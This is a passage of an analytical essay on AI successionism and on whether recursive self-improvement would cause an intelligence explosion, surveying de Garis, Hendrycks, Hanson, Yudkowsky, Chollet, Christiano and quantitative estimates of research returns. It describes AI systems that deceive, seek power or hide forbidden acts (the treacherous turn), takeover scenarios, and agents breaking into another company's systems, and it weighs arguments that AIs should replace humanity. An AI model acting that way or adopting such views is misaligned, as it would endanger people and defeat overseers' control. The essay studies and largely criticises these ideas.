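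De Garis wrote that building artilects would be inevitable "because we will choose to do it", citing human curiosity, the size of the future robot industry, and rivalry between the American and Chinese militaries. But people who can choose to build something can also choose not to. His better point is that each government chooses for itself and can't count on the others to hold back. That makes prevention a coordination problem, and people sometimes solve those.

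Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wants to prevent machines from outcompeting humans, but he has made the most developed argument that they will. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that evolution can happen without genes, as long as things vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers produce many variants, base new ones on old ones, and keep the ones that succeed. A company that lets an AI make quick decisions without supervision may outcompete a company that checks everything, so the unsupervised kind of AI spreads. Hendrycks expects that, over many rounds, this will favour systems that deceive people, gather power and look after their own interests.

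Moravec also described a contest that biology would lose, but he saw it as culture coming of age. Hendrycks concluded that developers should shape AI systems' motives and limit what those systems can do, and that institutions should reward cooperation, so that selection does not decide the outcome. Hendrycks is right that winning such a contest is no evidence of merit.

The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is that people do much of the selecting. Dog breeders selected for friendliness and got animals much gentler than wolves, and AI developers also discard models that behave badly. But developers can select only for the good behaviour they can observe, which is harder to judge in a model than in a dog, and commercial pressure gives them reasons not to check carefully.

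Even a sound argument for inevitability would not make replacement acceptable. Everyone will die eventually, and killing someone fifty years early is still murder.

### Is it permissible?

The charge of speciesism has some merit. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering merely because it was made of silicon. But anti-speciesism usually holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. Eight billion people have an interest in continuing to live, and most of them have plans and children. Even if Sutton is right that nothing about human DNA is sacred, there is still a strong objection to killing the people who carry it.

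The analogy with children has similar problems. Parents don't want an off switch for a child, but they do keep dangerous things like bleach locked away, and no parent thinks a child should be allowed to kill the neighbours. Children also don't normally replace their parents by force. Everyone alive in 1850 has since been replaced, but people don't consider that a massacre, because new people grew up while older people lived out their lives.

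The economist Robin Hanson offers a more careful version in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that inherits features from an earlier one, so AIs that inherit human culture are literally humanity's descendants. He also observes that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and to be wary of rivals living alongside them. However, a habit that evolution favoured isn't automatically a good guide to what people should do, and an AI competing with living people for land and electricity would be a rival as well as a descendant. Hanson's list of the descendants most worth indulging also includes those that do the least harm to other descendants, which would count against an AI that killed human children.

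De Garis's Terrans object that Cosmists who build artilects would risk the lives of everyone who said no, as well as their own. If 60 per cent of an audience votes to go ahead, the other 40 per cent still haven't agreed to the risk. He expected Terrans to attack first, in a war that would kill billions. He extrapolated that forecast from the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, so it deserves little weight, but people would probably not accept the risk from artilects quietly.

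One proposed way around the problem is for people to become machines. De Garis called those who want this Cyborgs. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AIs built from scratch but want transformed versions of themselves, such as uploaded minds, to take over. Torres adds that a person could welcome these beings and still want ordinary humans to live alongside them, but doubts that this would last, because the humans would use up resources that their superiors wanted. At the New York symposium, a biologist keen on merging with AI told Vox that only a select group would make the transition, which would leave the rest of humanity in the same position as before.

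Succession is easiest to justify when it is slow and voluntary. If people chose over several centuries to have fewer children, or to live as machines, nobody would have to die early or against their will. An intelligence explosion would leave no time for such a gradual choice. Most living people would still be in the middle of their lives, and a few companies would have made the decision for them.

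### Would it be good?

Faggella's definition of a worthy successor takes a large step from capability to moral value with only the word "subsequently" to connect them. Few people think a brilliant surgeon's pain matters more than a toddler's, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Her objection undercuts any ranking of species from a cosmic vantage point, but it doesn't rule out a valuable successor, since a conscious machine would also be someone to whom things could have value.

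The machine might not be conscious, however. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, which he called a "Disneyland without children". Ordinary competition could produce such a society. A system that can do research and run factories without feeling anything may displace one that spends computing power on feelings, and consciousness could disappear even as technology advanced.

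Some people who sympathise with succession would accept it only if the machines were conscious. The astronomer Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, but the title of Faggella's interview with him summarises his position as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". A model trained on human writing can describe sadness or joy fluently whether or not it feels either, so its descriptions are weak evidence of consciousness, and scientists have no agreed test for it. If humanity stepped aside for machines that were not conscious, the mistake would be permanent, because nobody would be left to notice it.

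Consciousness alone would not be enough, either, because a conscious successor could be miserable, or could spend a billion years counting sand with mild satisfaction. People who want a worthy successor therefore have to care which one appears, and they would have little say if developers rushed. Faggella told Sutner that he didn't think people would have much control over how humanity faded out, though they might manage "a nice way of bowing out". That is hard to reconcile with a project to specify what the successor should be like. Sutton's answer, in the title of Faggella's interview *Richard Sutton*, is that humanity "Never Had Control in the First Place". But partial control is worth having, just as it is for parents, who can't choose a child's character but still try to keep lead out of the drinking water.

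Successionists should see especially little loss in delay. If a successor's civilisation could last a billion years, waiting a century to get it right would use up one ten-millionth of that time. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point.

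The calculation has to include the risks of waiting. If each year carried a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, that permanently ruled out any successor, the risk over a century would be nearly 10 per cent. If a rushed project had a 50 per cent chance of producing a worthy successor, waiting a century would have to raise that chance above about 55 per cent to be worthwhile. That seems a modest requirement when nobody yet knows how to set a superintelligence's aims or tell whether it is conscious.

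Sutton distrusts central control and prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people and machines with different goals work together because both sides benefit. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports him urging "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Such cooperation works well among people, who usually need each other, but it offers less protection to anyone who has nothing left to trade.

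### Other species

Successionists write at length about the stars but very little about animals. Moravec is an exception, but his predictions are not reassuring. In *The Age of Robots*, he expected machines to work on an ever smaller scale until they had converted "coarse physical nature", which would include forests, into thought. By 1995, according to Elon University, he was describing a sphere of machine activity that would expand towards Earth and transform matter itself. He didn't think humanity would survive long in those conditions, and there is no obvious reason why other animals, such as whales, would survive longer.

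In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser noticed that many popular books of the time documented the loss of plant and animal species, while Moravec predicted new branches on the tree of life. Whether new branches could make up for lost ones depends on why the old ones matter. A million kinds of machine might be an improvement if only variety counts, but they would not replace what was lost if the lives of particular animals matter, or those of species that took millions of years to evolve.

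De Garis's Terrans don't speak for other species either, since they argue mainly for preserving humans. But the objections to replacing people mostly apply to replacing other animals too. Many animals have experiences, so replacing them with a successor that has none would also be a loss. Nobody can ask them for consent. And anyone who objects to speciesism has to count animals' interests as well, so Page's accusation of speciesism is awkward for a successionist to make.

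Merging with machines wouldn't solve this problem. Uploaded people would need chips and electricity just as AIs would, so they would compete with forests for land too.

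## 2008 to 2026: doubts that self-improvement would run away

Many AI researchers doubt that AI could far surpass humans, an assumption shared by the successionists and the people they alarm. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025 and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

The doubters also disagree with each other. Some think self-improvement would run into obstacles and never explode. Others expect an explosion that takes years and gives plenty of warning. Still others can imagine a very fast explosion, but think many companies and systems would share in it, so nobody would end up in sole charge. People often shift between these positions, although they have different consequences for developers. Only those who expect no explosion can tell developers that there is nothing to trigger.

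### Thousands of small insights

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing on their shared blog about whether AI self-improvement would run away. Thousands of people read along, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and the posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

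Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile going critical. In his account, an AI's own work is at first a tiny share of the thinking that goes into improving it. Past a certain point, each improvement helps it find the next, and it pulls away from everyone else. Hanson took this to mean that one system would go from unimportant to dominating the world in about a week, which he said would take about sixty doublings of ability, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that he expected years of growth before the critical point, and that even a two-year explosion would be fast enough for his argument.

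Hanson's favourite counterexample was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was unusually far-sighted, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

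The size of each improvement affects how far one lab can get ahead of another. In a made-up example, a thousand improvements of 1 per cent each multiply a system's ability about 21,000 times, as do three improvements of about 28 times each. If progress consists of the small improvements, a lab that is twenty of them ahead has a system only 22 per cent more capable than its rival's, but if it consists of the large ones, a lab that is one ahead has a system about 28 times as capable.

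When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, Hanson argued that intelligence, like whatever makes New York a good city, consists of thousands of little things. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, which is designed to do a job. Hanson added that secrets leak, and that while one team may have thirty insights its rivals lack, the rivals have thirty of their own. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency keeps its secrets. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with twenty fewer people taking a side.

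Hanson objected to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He said at the rematch that growth could be very quick on a world scale, but he doubted that it would be local.

Hanson has done well on that point so far. Several companies were still competing at the frontier in late 2026, and they had got there with better data, a great deal of engineering and enormous numbers of chips. Yudkowsky had imagined a first working prototype on a single 2 GHz processor, roughly an ordinary desktop computer. But Hanson was wrong about how an AI would get its knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him calling it reasonable to code knowledge this way until a system knew enough to learn for itself. Yudkowsky had said that intelligence was about being able to learn, and that storing sentences was a dead end. Language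 models later learned far more from reading text than Cyc did from hand-typed facts.

The close race doesn't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Until then, both he and Hanson could expect rivals to keep up. The leaks that Hanson's argument relied on could also stop. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published a report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from it, supposedly because it might help other companies develop similar techniques.

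### Chollet's case against any explosion

François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, denies that there would be an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI can help to build AI, but disputes the claim that this loop speeds up.

Chollet (2012) argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that physics did not seem to advance any faster from 1940 to 1990 than in the fifty years before, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially for centuries and each discovery gave later scientists better tools. He suggested that early researchers take the easy discoveries and leave the hard ones. He illustrated this by simulating a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers took turns, and each picked the most valuable set they could complete with limited effort. The first got 801 points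 on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

These three numbers don't look like the exponential decline Chollet took them to show. In an exponential decline, each researcher would have scored the same fraction of the previous one's total, and the third would have scored about 120 points. The simulation gives good reason to think that discoveries get harder, but it is weak evidence of how fast.

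He then imagined an AI that used each discovery to speed up its search for the next. In his equations, the total value of all possible discoveries was finite, which limited the speed-up, and each discovery was worth less than the last. Progress therefore slowed to a halt. Chalmers's argument has to rule out this kind of shrinking series of gains. The result follows from the assumption that there is only so much to find out about intelligence, which is probably true, but the limit could be far above human ability. Chollet himself allowed that progress could be exponential at the start if enough big discoveries were available, and this early period might be all that mattered to people living through it.

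In his better-known essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet also argued that intelligence comes from a mind, a body and a culture developing together. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long, and wrote that children raised in the wild never learn to speak and that exceptionally clever people don't take over the world. He concluded that improving the mind alone achieves as little as speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory.

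Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His most effective response was to ask whether each argument would also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and the cleverest chimpanzee has achieved little, but humans still went to the Moon. Differences among people are a poor guide to what is possible because all human brains are about the same size and share the same basic design.

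Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of those problems. Suppose a coin has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, the next flip would still have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. In the real world the coin is probably biased, and a simple rule for learning from experience puts the chance at about two-thirds. A method that uses such regularities can beat chance on nearly every problem anyone cares about.

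He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed all that human players had worked out over centuries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games only because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Simulating the training of a frontier model more or less requires training one, so an AI doing research has to wait for its experiments to finish.

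Chollet's argument is strongest on bottlenecks. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but said that another part of the system then becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, without faster computers to match, might make progress only fifty times faster. Even at that rate, a decade's work would take about ten weeks.

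A more efficient model lets a lab run more AI researchers straight away, while a discovery in physics creates more physicists slowly, if at all. AI research may therefore have stronger feedback than science does, and the history of science can't show whether that feedback would be enough for self-improvement to run away.

According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it would have made in about two at the earlier pace, and that AI assistance caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR stressed that this was very uncertain. If it is roughly right, Chollet was wrong to expect that better AI would leave the pace of AI research much as it was. But a self-improvement loop that soon fizzles out could also double the pace once.

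Chollet has built tests of what he thinks current systems lack. His ARC-AGI-3 uses game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out while playing. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the top models scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in 2026. The low scores support his view that skill in familiar settings doesn't automatically carry over to new ones, but they don't show how long this limitation will last. Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence.

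### Continuous does not mean slow

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could transform the world within a few years, but disagreed about what would come first. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it earlier. An AI that can do a decade of research in a year would therefore probably come before one that can do a century of research in a year, and would already be transforming the world.

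Christiano's test for a "slow takeoff" was whether the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy has lately grown at around 3 per cent, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. A "slow takeoff" would therefore be by far the fastest economic growth in history. "Continuous" is a better name for it, since he rejected a sudden jump.

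Yudkowsky objected that a system with nearly all the right ingredients can have almost none of the effect. The first nuclear reactor was very nearly critical an hour before it went critical, but it was producing hardly any power. Chimpanzees have most of what human brains have, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building rockets. Developers try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage, so he argued that they are unlikely to miss a huge gain that a small change would bring.

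The expectation of gradual progress seems right on average, but it is less reassuring about particular abilities. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human work, by economic value, to all of it. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

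Four years is far better than a week, since governments could react to accidents that people survived. But it is not long to negotiate a treaty, and nobody would announce when the four years had begun. People outside the labs would also have to receive the warning. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models internal if they could do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. The reason they gave most often for keeping models internal was the wish to stay ahead of competitors, followed by the shortage of computing power.

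A bigger problem is that a smooth rise in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. A system that can hide only 95 per cent of the evidence of a forbidden act still has a reason to behave, but it loses that reason once a slight improvement lets it hide everything. So if Christiano is right, people will have more time to solve alignment, but they will still have to solve it, and they might not see the most important warning signs.

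Even a gradual explosion may have drawbacks. More companies and countries would have dangerous systems at once, and would have to manage them while their economies were in upheaval. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a gradual explosion is, on the whole, more likely to end well than a sudden one, but is not safer in every respect.

Christiano's forecast has been the most accurate of these so far. AI became useful to programmers, then to AI researchers, and the labs issued public warnings about self-improvement before it was complete. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without causing a catastrophe, which is the sort of precursor he had in mind. His economic test is still unresolved, since world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Yudkowsky never expected the test to be passed. He thought growth could stay ordinary until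 an AI could seize control, so ordinary growth in 2026 also fits his forecast.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputed the philosophers' version of the argument. The hypothesis is that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and Thorstad says a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse it. Chalmers's step from somewhat superhuman AI to vastly superhuman AI assumes that growth in intelligence would continue through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad doubted this because good ideas get harder to find, some step in the process may not speed up, and chips and energy are limited. He thought that anyone predicting sustained acceleration despite these obstacles needed strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom hadn't supplied it.

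He added that intelligence may rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computers' chess ratings, for example, rose at a fairly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. The comparison depends heavily on the scale. On the usual chess scale, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no known natural unit that we could use to decide which description matters.

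Thorstad is right that Good's "unquestionably" was unjustified. But a missing proof is not evidence of safety, and when extinction is possible, people who want to go ahead also bear some of the burden of proof. Measuring the self-improvement loop is a better way to test his doubts. For instance, the futurist Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noah Smith, who hosts the blog, wrote in his introduction to the essay that he was agnostic about an explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one. If Smith is right, refuting the explosion would mainly show that there is more time before AI becomes that powerful.

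### A normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, shifted attention from what AI can do to how quickly people put it to use. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little from them for about forty years, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to be at least as careful with AI.

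Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people can go on deciding how much power to give AI. Even a brilliant system can't do much without access to a bank account, a factory or a power station. Their argument bears mainly on the claim that AI systems would take over what people depend on.

This is a plausible forecast for most workplaces, but it fits the AI labs much less well. A lab needs no regulator's approval to use its own model for research, and its staff are the people most eager to try it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code by June 2026, up from a few per cent before early 2025. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that this showed that Claude was a helpful tool, not "a great leap". He may be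 right, but adoption was certainly not slow. AI could go through many rounds of self-improvement inside a few companies before institutions such as hospitals had adopted it.

Slow adoption would then matter at the next stage, when a powerful system needed people to give it access to the wider world, but it might not be a reliable barrier. A system skilled at hacking doesn't need customers to give it access, and competing companies may grant access before checking whether they should. Narayanan and Kapoor have identified a way for people to stay in control, but it depends on people choosing to use it.

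### An explosion of many minds

Good wrote about "an ultraintelligent machine", in the singular. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, a fair question when so many agents and people contribute to the next model. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas went further in the journal Science in March 2026, arguing that intelligence has always been social and that the next intelligence explosion will be too. It would come from many people and AI agents working together rather than from one godlike mind. They therefore want AI agents to have institutions with checks and balances, like those people have built for each other.

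They are disputing what an explosion would look like and who would end up dominant, so their view is closer to Hanson's than to Chollet's. Developments in 2026 fit the description fairly well, since labs had begun to use teams of agents that delegate work to one another. But a population of agents need not be diverse. A lab might run a million copies of a single model, and if training gave that model the wrong aims, all the copies would share them and would be poor checks on one another.

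AI agents might also work together much better than people do. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with advice from four strong players. Yudkowsky used the game to show how poorly human brains combine, because they have to communicate through slow and ambiguous speech. Copies of a model can share files, notes and even weights. A society of such agents could outgrow human society even if no single agent were a genius.

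Dividing power among many parties does not protect the weaker members of a system either. In 1915 the American economy had many owners and no dictator, and more than twenty million horses and mules did essential work in it. By 1960 tractors and lorries had replaced most of them, and only about three million were left.

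## 1985 to 2026: whether the loop speeds up or dies out

Better AI gives more help with AI research, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, as Chollet and Thorstad both stressed, so later ones are harder. Whether self-improvement keeps speeding up depends on which effect is larger. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked through the simplest case, in which discoveries don't get harder.

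Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. Suppose AI took over the research behind those doublings and ran on the faster computers it produced. The first doubling would take two years. The AI researchers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Speed would become infinite at the four-year mark, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

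Toby Ord, who retells the example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A model with a singularity must stop fitting the world before a certain date. In Solomonoff's example, the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and nobody can refit a chip factory that quickly. Chip progress has also needed more and more researchers, so each advance does get harder.

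Most recent models deal with software, which needs no factories, but they still have to account for ideas getting harder to find.

### Jones's equation

They usually borrow one from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how technology drives economic growth. Papers on AI keep his equation and change what the letters stand for:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.

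The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes a staff of fixed size twice as long as the one before.

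With a fixed human staff, growth therefore keeps slowing down. Full automation changes this, because the number of AI researchers that a lab can run is its compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) as long as C stays fixed.

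When efficiency doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger, even though AI does all the research in both cases.

Most papers define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β, and every r below uses that definition. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 by the usual definition and 1.5 by Ord's. Both numbers are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the two definitions agree on whether progress accelerates, but their values aren't directly comparable.

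### Two loops from the same starting point

How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, written here as φ (phi), and on g, the growth rate at the start. Solving the equation gives the pace after t years, as a multiple of the pace at the start:

1 / (1 − φ × g × t)

If efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1. With φ at 0.5, progress is about 2.2 times as fast after one year and ten times as fast after about 1.6 years, when efficiency has risen 100-fold. The formula reaches infinity about two months later, so it must stop being accurate by then.

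With φ at −0.5, the pace falls to about half in the same 1.6 years and to about 15 per cent after ten years. Efficiency still rises about 42-fold over those ten years, so AI keeps improving even as the loop dies out. At the original pace, though, efficiency would have risen about 59,000-fold.

Both examples start from today's pace. But a lab that fully automated its research might go from thousands of researchers to millions, and that jump would speed up progress even if the loop then died out. Suppose research labour grows a thousandfold overnight, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, so that r is 0.5. Progress at first becomes about 32 times as fast. It slows quickly, but the lab gets about three years' worth of progress in the first three months and about five years' worth in the first year. That is an intelligence explosion in the sense that years of progress happen in months, even though r is well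 below 1. The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments, which could make the burst much smaller.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They concluded that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently. They thought it could be more than ten times as fast, but not thirty times without a major change of paradigm. They warned readers not to trust the exact numbers.

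### Measuring r

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency quadruples in the time it takes effort to double, r is 2.

Daniel Eth and Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They judged that the efficiency of language-model software doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort grows, which would put r above 1. They chose six months as a compromise between two kinds of estimate. Estimates for training gave about eight months but left out improvements that developers make after training. Estimates for the cost of running models gave about four months but included the effect of cheaper chips.

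Progress in language models may also be unusually fast. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general in which nearly half of the types had hardly improved over several decades, so a completely different kind of AI might advance more slowly.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in three fields. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and the 90 per cent interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

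Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Papers on language don't include all the work that helped language models. For example, residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, came largely from research on computer vision. The two also had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, not a year-by-year record. Jones designed his equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, not a thousandfold. Taken to the extreme, it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, when in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

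They tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth in staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Research effort measured this way grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which makes r about 0.96.

Most of these estimates concern the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relied mainly on efficiency in running models and got an r of 1.07.

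| Basis of the estimate | Source | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Papers on computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | Ho and Whitfill | about 0.96 | none given |
| Mainly the compute needed to run models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Several kinds of software | Forethought | none given | 1 to 4 |

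These figures make acceleration after full automation plausible but not close to certain. Most of the central values are above 1, but half of the ranges in the table include values below 1.

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging over the three fields gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assumed the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. Each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

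The 17-month estimate is less certain than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which implies that researchers make each other more productive. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. But the timing depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and nearly four years when λ is 0.5. Those are still short times for a government to prepare, but four years would allow much more preparation than 17 months.

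### Chips for experiments

If a lab's stock of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers could spend much of their time waiting for a turn to test their ideas.

Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what a lab spends on research. If the number of chips stays fixed and extra researchers can only partly make up for the lack of new ones, that share cuts every estimate of r by a factor of three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.63, and all the central values are then below 1.

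The size of that cut depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher can pick out the few experiments worth running, or learn from a small one what others would learn from a big one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually sets a limit, however much labour there is.

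In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, as they would if compute could easily replace researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which is high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

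Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the newest models, instead of raw compute. Calculations had become cheaper, but models had grown so much that the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. Measured this way, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, so much easier that a fixed human staff could set one off without AI.

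Neither result deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the labs used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a problem for a study of how labs substitute between experiments and staff. The assumed ratio may also be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

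The result that better supports an explosion is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

However, a limit might be too high to prevent an explosion. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson used a standard formula to calculate that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That rules out a singularity, but a year's worth of progress at today's pace would still take only 12 days. With an elasticity of 0.5, and labour and compute given equal weight, the same formula allows no more than a doubling of the pace. Labs would have to know the elasticity quite accurately to predict what would happen.

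Eth and Davidson suggest that better software will reduce the compute that experiments need. That is true if researchers can test ideas on models of a fixed ability, which take less compute every year. But if they need to test on something close to the newest model, and the lab uses the compute it saves to make that model better, experiments will take as much compute as before. Researchers can already learn some things about large models from very small ones, but nobody knows how much they can learn this way.

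The estimates of r may also understate how much past software progress depended on compute. A team led by Hans Gundlach retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, they found that software efficiency rose about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of this was independent of scale. Most of the rest came from innovations such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which helps much more in large training runs than in small ones.

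If labs stopped adding chips, they might find fewer innovations of this kind, and r would be lower than the historical figures suggest. But they would still have their existing enormous data centres, so they could keep looking for algorithms that work well at that scale.

### Data and stubborn tasks

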